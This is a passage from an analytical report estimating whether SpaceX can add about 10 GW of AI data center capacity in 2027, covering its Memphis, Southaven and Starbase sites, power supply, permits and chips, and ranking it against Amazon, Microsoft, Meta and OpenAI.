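Some of that 7.7 GW has a site. The analysts had identified more than 9 GW in all, but they also describe it as power "coming online", which may exclude what was already running. About 4 GW of the plan has no known site if the 9 GW is a total, or 2.3 GW if it comes on top of the 1.7 GW already installed.

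SpaceX may well have chosen the missing sites already. On 14 September, SemiAnalysis told clients about more than 2 GW of new sites at Colossus 2 and Starbase before any of the data halls had gone up, and SpaceX must have chosen those sites even earlier. But a site that shows no activity in November 2026 still needs a year of work.

| Site | Status in autumn 2026 | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | Installed | 0.34 GW |
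| Colossus 2, Memphis and Southaven | Partly installed, expanding | 1.25 GW, to double by early January |
| – MiniHard | Building finished or nearly so | 0.45 to 0.5 GW |
| – Gun Range | Due by the end of November | Not stated |
| – Spam | Due in December | Not stated |
| Starbase, Texas | Under construction | 0.75 GW of turbines permitted |
| TeraFab, Texas | Possible | Not stated |

Colossus 2 began as a warehouse in Memphis and now covers several sites on both sides of the Tennessee–Mississippi border. In early December, Musk wrote that its IT power would double in about 30 days, according to 钛媒体's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*, which puts the current figure at 1,246 MW. Doubling that would give Colossus 2 about 2.5 GW. With Colossus 1, the total would be 2.8 GW, within SpaceX's year-end forecast of 2.5 to 3 GW.

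But the 1,246 MW is hard to reconcile with SpaceX's reports. Adding Colossus 1 brings it to 1.6 GW, while SpaceX reported 1.7 GW for the end of September and about 2 to 2.2 GW for the end of October. Either the 1,246 MW is out of date, or SpaceX has installed chips that still lack electricity or cooling. In the second case, part of the doubling would come from switching on machines that SpaceX has already counted. That would make 30 days easier to believe but add less to the total.

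MiniHard, in Memphis, was the company's first data center on empty land. Colossus 1 and the first part of Colossus 2 are in converted buildings. Gun Range is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (Strebig, 2026) describes a former police training ground that is probably the same site. The city gave the 51 acres to an affiliate of SpaceX in exchange for 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million, and on 1 September it approved plans for a building of about 660,000 square feet. SemiAnalysis thought in 2025 that two million square feet could hold more than 1 GW. At that density, Gun Range would hold at least 330 MW.

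The third addition, Spam, is named after the canned-meat factory on its site. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that SpaceX will eventually replace the factory. (SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI.) Musk wrote around the end of October that Gun Range was on track to operate by the end of November and Spam in December.

The Starbase data center site is beside the Port of Brownsville, about 13 miles west of the launch pad at SpaceX's South Texas rocket base. *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells* (Walton, 2026) gives the data center's cost as $24 billion. *SpaceX Starbase Permit Request Lists 4.3 GW of Bloom Energy Fuel Cells* (Voltgrid News, 2026) attributes that estimate to SpaceX and says it covers only the initial phases. At the costs per gigawatt discussed earlier, $24 billion would buy only 0.5 to 1.1 GW.

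TeraFab is the least certain. Musk plans to build this very large chip factory in Grimes County, Texas, and SpaceX representatives have discussed it with county officials. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude that the site will probably include a data center for outside customers, but they do not show that construction has begun.

### How fast SpaceX builds

SemiAnalysis reports that xAI built the 300 MW of Colossus 1 in 122 days. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) dates the start of Colossus 2 to the purchase of the warehouse on 7 March 2025. By 22 August, satellite images showed 119 chillers at the site, enough to cool about 200 MW. Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to reach a similar amount. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected MiniHard to be faster still, reaching 450 to 500 MW about five months after its frame began to go up in March 2026.

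These times start at different points, and none of them necessarily ends with working chips. The Colossus 2 count ends with cooling equipment, and the MiniHard count leaves out finding land and preparing the ground. SpaceX added only 0.3 GW of chips in the third quarter, less than MiniHard alone can hold, although the building was due in August. The October figures imply an increase of 0.3 to 0.5 GW, which might be chips being installed at MiniHard. If so, the chips came about two months after the building.

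At about 95 MW a month, MiniHard is the fastest of the three. SpaceX needs to add 0.83 GW a month in 2027, so it would have to keep about nine such buildings under construction all year. The capacity under construction at any time is the monthly addition multiplied by the build time:

0.83 GW a month × 5 months = 4.2 GW.

SemiAnalysis saw 3.6 GW under construction. If SpaceX finishes every building in five months and immediately starts another of the same size, it will complete about 8.6 GW in a year, close to the 10 GW it needs. If each building takes ten months, the same 3.6 GW yields only 4.3 GW a year, and SpaceX would need 8.3 GW under construction at once to reach 10 GW. So the plan depends heavily on whether SpaceX can repeat MiniHard's speed.

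There are reasons to think the sites can be ready by the end of 2027. A company usually learns from its first building on empty land how to put up the next one faster, and Knuhtsen and colleagues expect Gun Range to take about four months. SpaceX can also put up separate buildings at the same time. It is trying to buy hundreds of homes near Colossus 2, partly to house construction workers.

But Gun Range and Spam are close to MiniHard, in an area where SpaceX already has crews, power lines and a working relationship with the city. The remaining gigawatts need new locations. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who believe in the plan, wrote that building more than 10 GW in a year would be "a different story", because SpaceX would have to search the whole country for land with gas and easy permits. That search comes before the five months begin. It seems safer to assume five months for more buildings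 around Memphis and much longer for the first building at a new location.

### Earlier targets and what SpaceX delivered

SpaceX has a better record on targets than Musk's reputation would suggest, at least over a few months.

| Expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Musk, January 2026: Colossus 2 offers 1 GW | About 1.1 GW of chips installed by the end of June, roughly five months late |
| Solaris, a turbine rental company, 2025: over 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027 | Over 1.2 GW on site at Southaven by July 2026, well ahead of schedule |
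| SpaceX, August 2026: over 2 GW of compute by the end of 2026 | About 2 to 2.2 GW by the end of October, roughly two months early |

(The first outcome is SpaceX's reported total minus the third of a gigawatt at Colossus 1. The turbines at Southaven may include some that SpaceX did not rent from Solaris.)

The August target is the most relevant because SpaceX gave it to investors and it uses the same measure as the 13 GW. But SpaceX already had 1.4 GW installed by then and MiniHard was almost finished, so the forecast mostly covered equipment that was on site or on its way. By contrast, most of the buildings for the 13 GW did not exist in October 2026. The January claim is a better guide to Musk's claims about unfinished sites, and it was wrong by about five months. A similar delay in the 2027 program would leave SpaceX with 5.6 to 8.5 GW at the end of 2027 on the growth paths described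 earlier, depending on its starting capacity and the timing of the delay.

### Power at Memphis and Southaven

Knuhtsen and colleagues count 8 GW of power and 9 GW of data centers. The shortfall is probably larger than 1 GW, because cooling and electrical losses also need power. If this overhead adds a fifth to the load, 8 GW can run 6.7 GW of computers, and 13 GW of computers needs 15.6 GW. SpaceX would have to find another 7.6 GW, before allowing for spare generators.

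| Source | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Southaven, 69 temporary turbines | Over 1.2 GW | On site in July 2026, removal due by July 2027 |
| Southaven, 41 permanent turbines | About 1.2 GW | Permit upheld in November 2026 |
| Starbase, 35 temporary turbines | 0.75 GW | Permitted, installation begun |
| Starbase, 8 permanent turbines | 0.71 GW | Permitted, no start date |
| Starbase, fuel cells | 4.3 GW | Permit requested |

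The permanent turbines will replace the temporary ones, so the five rows can't all be added together. After the replacement, the two sites would have about 6.2 GW, of which SpaceX has permits for only 1.9 GW. Memphis also has grid power and some turbines at Colossus 1. Even with those, the publicly documented supply seems to fall short of 8 GW unless one adds the fuel cells or sources that SemiAnalysis describes to paying clients.

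xAI put its main power plant in Southaven because opposition in Memphis was strong and Mississippi was more accommodating. In mid-2025 it bought a former Duke Energy plant there, about a kilometer from the state line, and the state let it run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. The site grew from 27 turbines in February 2026 to 69 in July. That month SpaceX agreed with the state regulator to remove all 69, as Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, reports. Strebig gives the deadline as July 2027.

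SpaceX therefore has to replace the whole plant in the first half of 2027, ending up with about the same capacity as before, while also expanding the data centers that depend on it. The state permit board removed one obstacle in November when it upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines after a two-day hearing (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). SpaceX could also move the temporary turbines to other sites, which Knuhtsen and colleagues describe as part of the plan. That could provide another 1.2 GW if the new locations grant permits.

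Power for Colossus 2 already looks tight. With 2.5 GW of computers, the complex would draw about 3 GW, and the Southaven plant could provide only two fifths of that. The rest has to come from the grid or from generators that SpaceX has added since July. Musk's 30-day doubling therefore depends on power supply as well as construction.

When thousands of chips start or stop a calculation together, the load can change faster than a turbine can follow, and batteries absorb the difference. They can also cover a short outage. At a load of 3 GW, the batteries at Colossus 2 would last about two hours. That is useful in Mississippi, which had some of the most frequent power outages in the country in 2024 and 2025, about 2.5 interruptions a year according to Harress. But batteries don't generate energy, so they cannot make up for missing turbines.

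### Power at Starbase

SpaceX plans to generate all its own electricity at Starbase. The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026) describes the 8 September application for two sets of gas turbines. The first set is 35 temporary units with a combined output of 748 MW. Eight larger permanent turbines, with a combined output of 708 MW, are to replace them. SpaceX listed the start dates for construction and operation as "TBD".

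Without a grid connection, the site has to keep some capacity in reserve. If one of the eight permanent turbines fails, the remaining seven produce 620 MW. Cooling and losses add a fifth to the power the computers use, so that is enough for about 517 MW of computers. The temporary units are much smaller, so losing one would matter less. Either way, the approved turbines support roughly half a gigawatt of computing, about 5 percent of what SpaceX wants to add in 2027.

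The much larger fuel-cell plan is at an earlier stage. On 13 November, SpaceX asked the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality for permission to install about 4.3 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Each unit produces 325 kilowatts, so SpaceX would need more than 13,000. Voltgrid News found no confirmed contract, delivery date or gas supply, and it was unclear whether the fuel cells would replace the turbines or add to them.

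Bloom probably can't deliver SpaceX's 4.3 GW of fuel cells by the end of 2027. A Bloom executive expects the company to be producing 4 to 5 GW a year by then, double its 2026 rate, according to *SpaceX хоче забезпечити центр обробки даних Starmind "брудною" енергією* (Сизов, 2026). If production rises steadily from 2 to 2.5 GW a year to 4 to 5 GW, Bloom will make 3 to 3.75 GW during 2027. Some of that will go to other customers, including Oracle, which has contracted 1.2 GW and may take up to 2.8 GW. If SpaceX got half of Bloom's 2027 output, it would have 1.5 to 1.9 GW of fuel cells at the end of the year.

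Fuel cells still have an advantage over ordinary gas turbines because turbine makers have order backlogs into the early 2030s, Сизов reports. SpaceX may be choosing fuel cells because it cannot get enough turbines.

It is also unclear whether the fuel cells would supply any of the 13 GW. SpaceX told the regulator that the cells would power a facility that trains AI for Starmind, its planned network of data centers in orbit. According to Сизов, that facility will use chips that SpaceX is still designing for its satellites. The 13 GW consists of Nvidia GPUs. If the fuel cells are for a separate project, SpaceX has even less power for the Nvidia systems in its 2027 plan.

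### Permits, fines and neighbors

The fuel-cell permit depends partly on whether the fuel cells and the turbines legally count as one project. Federal rules are looser for a project that emits less than 250 tons a year of each major pollutant. SpaceX expects the fuel cells to emit 245 tons of carbon monoxide and 57 tons of nitrogen oxides, and the turbine permit allows 248.86 tons of nitrogen oxides. Each is below the limit on its own, but together they could emit about 306 tons of nitrogen oxides.

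SpaceX argues that the two projects are economically independent. But regulators may combine emission sources that have the same owner, belong to the same industry and stand on adjacent land, as 凤凰网's *SpaceX为Starmind数据中心申请燃料电池供电，排放许可面临合并审批争议* (2026) explains. The two projects have the same owner and share a site. If the Texas regulator combines them, SpaceX will face a stricter and probably slower review.

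In September, at an awkward time for SpaceX, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused permits for data center projects. He lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a longer pause, but his administration resumed approvals in mid-November. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, found from satellite images that SpaceX had begun installing its 35 turbines before it received the permit. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected in *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) that the regulator had resumed approvals without telling the public.

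Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and has said she cannot stop data centers that already have permits (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*). A decision on the fuel-cell application before that date would therefore protect SpaceX. The turbine application took 69 days, from 8 September to 16 November, even though the pause covered most of that time. If the fuel-cell application takes equally long, the decision will come on 21 January, two days after Hinojosa takes office.

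Mississippi regulators have challenged SpaceX but have not stopped it. *SpaceX AI in talks with Mississippi regulators over data center issues* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $6.1 million, at $25,000 a day, for construction without permits. The company wants to settle all the claims at once, and Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026) reports that it is cooperating with the state. Anthropic pays SpaceX about $41 million a day for Colossus 1, so the full penalty equals less than four hours of that rent. Fines of this size give SpaceX little reason to wait for a permit.

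Neighbors of the Southaven plant complain about noise, which is the other reason SpaceX is trying to buy homes nearby. Local politics has not slowed the company much either. Charlie Hoots, the only Southaven alderman to vote against the design of the new data center, told Strebig that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished", and he regretted that the city had no ordinance on data centers.

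SpaceX may have a harder time getting approval in new places. It started in Southaven before opposition to data centers had spread across the country. In November 2026, voters rejected data centers in many local ballots. SpaceX needs several more gigawatts of sites within months, so it would fall behind if many towns required a year of hearings.

### Chips

At 2.0 to 2.26 kilowatts per GB300, adding 10 GW in a year would take 4.4 to 5 million chips. That is 370,000 to 420,000 a month, roughly double the 200,000 that Musk described in October. SpaceX could reach 10 GW with fewer of the newer Vera Rubin chips if each draws more power, but each delivery would then include more equipment and need more electricity.

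The forecasts of worldwide data center construction give a rough idea of the share of Nvidia's output that SpaceX would need, assuming that Nvidia's systems fill two thirds of all new capacity. If the world adds 50 GW in 2027, as SemiAnalysis expects, about 33 GW would be Nvidia systems, and SpaceX would need 30 percent of them. If the world adds only 25 GW, as Gerstner guessed, SpaceX would need 60 percent.

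The first share is large but possible for a customer that has given up Google's and AMD's chips. The second is hard to imagine, because Microsoft, Meta and Oracle also want Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia would not want to depend so heavily on one buyer. The understanding with Nvidia that Musk mentioned in August is weaker than an order. SpaceX's equipment lease, signed on 1 December, is firmer, but its $51.3 billion covers only about 1 to 2.3 GW at the costs per gigawatt given earlier.

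The last chips also have to arrive by the middle of November 2027 to be ready by the end of the year, even with Epoch AI's shortest installation time of a month and a half. A fault in SpaceX's own rack design for the Vera Rubin chips could delay every site at once.

Still, chips seem less likely than power to delay SpaceX. Nvidia can redirect finished systems from one customer to another in a few weeks, especially if other companies' buildings are late, but no supplier can redirect several gigawatts of turbines and gas pipelines that quickly.

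### What should be visible by mid-2027

If a data center takes five months to build and another month and a half to fill with chips, construction must start by mid-June 2027 for it to be ready by the end of the year. The installed-chip figures below follow the growth paths described earlier.

| Date | If the plan is on course |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Gun Range and Spam are operating, and SpaceX has 2.5 to 3 GW installed |
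| About 5 January 2027 | Colossus 2 has about 2.5 GW of IT power |
| 19 January | Texas has approved the fuel cells, or SpaceX has another large source of power |
| 31 March | SpaceX has 3.7 to 4.7 GW installed |
| Mid-June | The last buildings needed for 2027 are going up |
| 30 June | SpaceX has 5.6 to 6.8 GW installed, with another 6.2 to 7.4 GW under construction or waiting for chips |
| July | The 41 permanent turbines have replaced the 69 temporary ones at Southaven |

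The first two dates will show little about 2027, because the buildings already exist and SpaceX has usually met such short-term targets. The amount under construction in June will show more. To meet its 2027 plan, SpaceX will need about twice the 3.6 GW that SemiAnalysis saw under construction in November, even though most of those buildings will be finished by then. Satellite images will show the amount weeks before SpaceX reports second-quarter results. If it is only 3 or 4 GW, SpaceX will probably end 2027 with 9 to 11 GW at most, however many chips Nvidia can supply.

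## How SpaceX's plan ranks against other companies' buildouts

SpaceX has less installed data center capacity than Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Meta, and would probably still have less than most of them at the end of 2027. But if it builds on schedule, it would add more capacity during 2027 than any of them.

Of the other companies, Amazon publishes the figures easiest to compare with SpaceX's. The best-known numbers for Microsoft and Meta are for contracts, and OpenAI rents most of the computing it uses.

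### Amazon

Amazon says its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), added 3.9 GW of power capacity in 2025 and expects to double its total by the end of 2027. The company doesn't give the total in gigawatts, but a minimum can be calculated from the 2025 addition and chief executive Andy Jassy's statement that AWS doubled its capacity between 2022 and 2025.

If AWS's capacity doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, it added as much in those three years as it had at the start. It added 3.9 GW in 2025 alone, so it had at least 3.9 GW at the end of 2022 and at least 7.8 GW at the end of 2025. If capacity doubles again by the end of 2027, AWS will have at least 15.6 GW.

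(One of Jassy's remarks invites a different calculation. CRN's *Andy Jassy On AWS’ $244B Backlog, Trainium4 And AI Chips Strategy* quotes him as saying that the 3.9 GW was "twice what we had in 2022", which would put all of AWS at just under 2 GW that year. He almost certainly meant the total. On the October 2025 call, quoted in Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?*, he said that total capacity had doubled since 2022.)

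The minimum is too low because it includes no AWS additions in 2023 and 2024. It also implies that AWS will keep adding 3.9 GW a year, even though Amazon spent $94.8 billion more on property and equipment in the year to September 2026 than in the year before (Amazon, 2026). If AWS added 1 GW in each of 2023 and 2024, it had 11.8 GW at the end of 2025 and will have 23.6 GW at the end of 2027.

A Morgan Stanley forecast supports the higher estimate. According to TMTPost's *大摩：2027年超大规模及新兴云厂商数据中心新增算力将同比激增48%*, the bank expects hyperscalers and neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) to add 32 GW in 2027, 48 percent more than in 2026. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta account for about 85 percent of the 2027 total, an average of 6.8 GW each. If their share is the same in 2026, they add an average of 4.6 GW each that year. Over the two years, that is an average of 11.4 GW per company,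 close to the 11.8 GW that AWS would need.

Amazon's measure is fairly close to SpaceX's. On the October 2025 call, Jassy said the capacity "consists of power, data center and chips", according to Digital Commerce 360, so a data center without chips apparently doesn't count. But AWS also runs ordinary servers, and Amazon doesn't say whether the figure includes cooling. If it does, and the overhead is a fifth, Amazon's minimum for the end of 2027 falls to 13 GW of IT power, the same as SpaceX's target.

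By July 2026, AWS had customer agreements worth $496 billion in future revenue (Fortune, 2026). Amazon had raised its 2026 spending plan to $220 billion, and Jassy expected demand to exceed capacity in 2027 as well (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). In October, Jassy promised "meaningfully more" spending in 2027 and said Amazon had planned its spending for the next eight to ten quarters (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*).

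### Microsoft's 10 gigawatts

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported that Microsoft contracted more than 10 GW between January and early August 2026. SpaceX plans to add about 10 GW in 2027, but the two figures are hardly comparable because Microsoft's is capacity under contract and SpaceX's is capacity it plans to add within the year.

SpaceX's figure covers computing equipment it wants installed by a certain date. Microsoft's figure combines leases of data center space, contracts with neoclouds, construction starts on its own sites and binding agreements to buy electricity. The analysts caution that these commitments contribute to capacity in late 2027 and 2028. If a third of Microsoft's 10 GW were running by the end of 2027, the gain would be 3.3 GW.

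The 10 GW may also include double-counted capacity, because a company can sign one contract for a building and another for its electricity. SemiAnalysis would have to remove the overlap.

The price suggests that much of the 10 GW doesn't come with working computers. Microsoft committed roughly $300 billion, or $30 billion per gigawatt. At the ordinary rental price of $12 billion per gigawatt per year, renting GPUs for five years would cost $60 billion per gigawatt. So Microsoft must be getting something cheaper for a large part of the money, such as buildings it still has to fill with chips.

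Microsoft is short of capacity in the meantime, partly because it sharply reduced its leasing in late 2024. This is why Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues thought Microsoft might rent 3 GW from SpaceX. If it did, the same 3 GW would count toward both SpaceX's installed total and Microsoft's contracted total.

The rankings below avoid such double counting by assigning capacity to the company that installs and runs the computers. A leased building's capacity is counted under the tenant that fills it with its own machines, and rented GPUs are counted under the cloud company that operates them.

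### Meta, OpenAI and Oracle

Meta contracted more than 5 GW of rented cloud computing and leased data center space in the first half of 2026, according to *SemiAnalysis驳斥“算力过剩论”* (龙, 2026), a Chinese summary of a SemiAnalysis article. That figure does not include everything Meta is building itself. Its two largest construction sites account for another 2.5 GW. SpaceX had 3.6 GW under construction at all its sites four months later.

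Only the leased space would count toward Meta's own capacity here, because the cloud computing belongs to Meta's suppliers, which may include other hyperscalers. In October, Amazon named Meta and OpenAI among the customers that had recently signed new agreements with AWS.

OpenAI had about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. That October it signed a $250 billion contract with Microsoft, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate at about 7 GW. Microsoft has to supply that capacity, so adding it to Microsoft's total would count it twice.

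The 7 GW figure also depends on the assumed price and duration. The same analysts say OpenAI pays Microsoft about $14 billion per gigawatt per year. At that price, $250 billion buys 7 GW for about two and a half years, or 3.6 GW for five years.

A large site can fall far behind schedule. Oracle, another of OpenAI's suppliers, told investors in June 2026 that it would begin delivering capacity from a campus in New Mexico in the first half of 2027. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) forecasts no capacity from the campus before 2029.

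The campus was supposed to have two gas-fired power plants, each with permitted emissions just below the 250 tons at which stricter federal rules apply. State regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons of nitrogen oxides. Oracle withdrew the turbines and applied for Bloom Energy fuel cells instead, which need a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators then opened a full review.

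SpaceX has a similar plan at Starbase. Its turbines are also just below the limit, and it has also applied for Bloom fuel cells without a confirmed gas supply. SpaceX may find gas more easily in South Texas, but a delay like Oracle's would remove the site's largest source of power from the 2027 plan.

Projects that companies have only announced are even less reliable, so the rankings exclude them. For example, the developer Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus with the first 300 MW due in 2026, but Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros found no construction in satellite images.

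The table collects the main figures. "No" in the last column marks a figure that one shouldn't rank against SpaceX's installed or planned total.

| Company | GW | Stage | Measure | Date | Source | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 1.7 | Installed | Nameplate compute | 30 September 2026 | SpaceX | Yes |
| SpaceX | 13 | Planned total | Nameplate compute | End of 2027 | Musk, October 2026 | Yes |
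| Amazon | At least 7.8 | Installed | Power capacity | End of 2025 | Calculated from Amazon and Jassy | Roughly |
| Amazon | At least 15.6 | Planned total | Power capacity | End of 2027 | Calculated from Amazon and Jassy | Roughly |
| CoreWeave | 1.7 | Expected total | Active power | End of 2026 | Knuhtsen and colleagues, June 2026 | Roughly |
| Microsoft | Over 10 | Contracted | Mixed | January to August 2026 | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | No |
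| Meta | Over 5 | Contracted | Not stated | First half of 2026 | 龙 | No |
| Meta | 2.5 | Under construction, two campuses | Probably critical IT power | July 2026 | 龙 | No |
| OpenAI | 1.9 | In use, mostly rented | Probably IT power | End of 2025 | Epoch AI | No |
| OpenAI | About 7 | Contracted from Microsoft | Estimated from the price | October 2025 | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | No |

### SpaceX's place in three rankings

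| Ranking | SpaceX (GW) | Others (GW) | SpaceX's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed, autumn 2026 | About 2 | Amazon at least 8, Google about 10 | Fifth or lower |
| Total at the end of 2027 | 13, if on time | Amazon 16 to 24, Google 14 to 20 | Fourth or fifth |
| Added during 2027 | 10 to 10.5, if on time | Average of the four largest 6.8 | First |

SpaceX is clearly behind the four hyperscalers in installed capacity. By Morgan Stanley's figures, they add an average of 4.6 GW each in 2026, about twice SpaceX's total capacity at the end of October. SpaceX may also be behind Oracle, but it is probably ahead of CoreWeave. SpaceX expects to have 2.5 to 3 GW at the end of the year, while CoreWeave expects to have 1.7 GW.

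The second ranking depends mainly on Microsoft and Meta. A company that adds the Morgan Stanley average in 2026 and 2027 gains 11.4 GW, so it needs only 1.6 GW from earlier years to reach 13 GW. Microsoft certainly had that much, since it was OpenAI's main supplier for years and runs a large general cloud business. Meta may add less than the average, and SpaceX could then pass it and finish fourth.

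These places are for total data center capacity. SpaceX would do better in a ranking of AI computing alone.

The hyperscalers' totals are easier to predict than SpaceX's. SemiAnalysis's forecast of the data centers that North American hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent over six months. SpaceX raised its 2027 target by a third or more within a few months.

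Even a short delay would drop SpaceX from first place in the third ranking. If the whole program ran one quarter late, SpaceX would add only 6 to 6.5 GW in 2027, slightly less than the average hyperscaler. If it kept installing chips at its late-2026 rate, it would add 3.4 to 5.3 GW. If Amazon and Google spend as much as SemiAnalysis expects, each could add up to 10 GW, nearly as much as SpaceX would add on schedule.

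SpaceX's plan also does not fit within Morgan Stanley's forecast, which assigns 85 percent of the total to the four hyperscalers and leaves only 4.8 GW for all neoclouds combined. The bank either excludes SpaceX from that group or expects it to build far less than planned. TMTPost published the forecast on 17 October, three days before SpaceX raised its target, but the 6 to 8 GW of additions that SemiAnalysis had attributed to Musk in August would also have exceeded 4.8 GW.

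But such forecasts have risen quickly. In February 2026, *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Bajarin, 2026) cited industry estimates that GPUs would need nearly 20 GW of additional capacity by 2027. SpaceX's 10 GW would have been about half of that, but it is a fifth of SemiAnalysis's October forecast, which covers all kinds of data centers.

### Is SpaceX the fastest builder in the world?

Knuhtsen and colleagues write that SpaceX "may be" the fastest data center builder in the world, ahead even of its Chinese peers. The claim is strongest for individual sites such as MiniHard, which SpaceX was building at roughly 95 MW a month.

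A smaller project in New Jersey shows how unusual that is. In March 2025 the developer DataOne promised the first 50 MW of a campus for the neocloud Nebius within four months. It took ten or eleven months, a rate of about 5 MW a month, which Knuhtsen and colleagues call very fast by industry standards in their June article. The comparison favors SpaceX, because DataOne had no record of building data centers in the United States and a larger site naturally adds more megawatts per month, but SpaceX's rate is still nearly twenty times DataOne's.

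The New Jersey project also shows that finishing a building quickly doesn't guarantee that its computers will be running soon. DataOne put up the shell very fast, then needed much longer to install the cooling and electrical equipment. Short build times at SpaceX don't guarantee early computing either.

SpaceX has not been the fastest so far at adding capacity company-wide. AWS added 1.2 GW in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to a Bank of America note cited by Lahiri (2026) in *Is Amazon Underestimated?*. SpaceX added 1.1 GW in the year to September 2026. Even if a sixth of Amazon's figure is cooling and other overhead, AWS added about 1 GW that quarter, almost as much as SpaceX added in the whole year.

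SpaceX and Amazon are closer if only AI chips are counted. In October 2026, Jassy said AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. That is about 188,000 a month, slightly fewer than the 200,000 GB300s Musk described that month. Many of Amazon's accelerators are its own Trainium chips, which are less powerful than a GB300, so SpaceX may have been adding more AI computing than Amazon by then.

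SpaceX would need an even larger speed advantage in 2027. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 60 GW under construction worldwide in October. SpaceX's 3.6 GW is 6 percent of that, yet the company would have to deliver about 20 percent of the world's additions in 2027. To do so, it would have to turn construction into finished capacity more than three times as fast as the rest of the industry, or start much more construction very soon. MiniHard makes that speed possible for some sites, but SpaceX has not yet built that fast at several new sites at once.

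In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, had about 7 percent as much computing capacity as Colossus 2. If that estimate is based on Epoch AI's figure of 1.11 million H100 equivalents for Colossus 2, Horinger has about 78,000.

This supports SemiAnalysis's claim only in part. Epoch AI attributes much of China's disadvantage to chips, since Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia and its best ones use more energy for the same work. A Chinese company could put up buildings as quickly as SpaceX and still have little computing capacity. Testing the claim about speed would require knowing when construction began at comparable Chinese sites and when their computers started working.

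### Will SpaceX be the biggest AI cloud?

In their title, Knuhtsen and colleagues predict that SpaceX will be the world's biggest AI cloud. An AI cloud rents AI computing to other companies, so the capacity SpaceX keeps for Grok and Cursor doesn't count. The prediction could refer to rented capacity or revenue.

If SpaceX rents out half of what it adds in 2027, as SemiAnalysis assumed in August, it will have about 5 GW of new capacity for customers. With Colossus 1 and the other chips it already rents out, the total might be 6 GW. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is estimated at 7 GW. Microsoft is unlikely to deliver all of that by the end of 2027, but it has other AI customers too. SpaceX could be first or second by capacity, though Amazon and Google also rent out large numbers of AI chips.

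SpaceX is much further behind AWS in revenue. Its AI segment took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $46.0 billion for AWS. AWS earns much of its revenue from storage, databases and ordinary computing, but Amazon expects the whole business to grow by more than 40 percent in 2027. If AWS grows 40 percent a year, its annualized revenue would reach about $280 billion in the last quarter of 2027.

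SemiAnalysis has forecast that SpaceX's revenue will reach $300 billion a year by the end of 2027, slightly more than the $280 billion it would need to match AWS. SpaceX's known contracts with Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI bring in about $28 billion a year. To match AWS, it would need another $252 billion a year from its 5 GW of new rentals, or about $50 billion per gigawatt, which is the top of the range SemiAnalysis considers possible. At the ordinary price of $12 billion per gigawatt, SpaceX would earn about $88 billion a year, including the known contracts.

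The prediction is easier to defend for AI revenue alone. If a third of AWS's revenue came from AI at the end of 2027, that would be $93 billion a year, which SpaceX could match with rents of $13 billion per gigawatt. The one-third share is arbitrary, but even if it were half, SpaceX would need about $22 billion per gigawatt, well below what Anthropic pays now.

Jassy would object to the comparison. In October he contrasted AWS with companies that are "primarily hosting GPUs or renting short-term data center capacity". He argued that AWS customers can keep their data and applications in the same place as their AI models, and that they then buy more storage and computing there. He has an obvious interest in the distinction, but SpaceX itself sells access to its Grok 4.7 model through Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers.

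SpaceX may also face more competition for short contracts. According to 龙, SemiAnalysis thinks that few other companies can offer large amounts of computing with a 90-day exit, because an ordinary neocloud needs multi-year contracts to repay its lenders. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could offer such terms but have more valuable uses for their capacity, so Oracle and Meta are the likely imitators. Meta has a strong incentive, since at $50 billion per gigawatt per year it could earn $10 billion a year by renting out just 200 MW. If Meta did this on a large scale, SpaceX might still have the most capacity for rent, but it would struggle to keep charging the prices it needs to overtake AWS.
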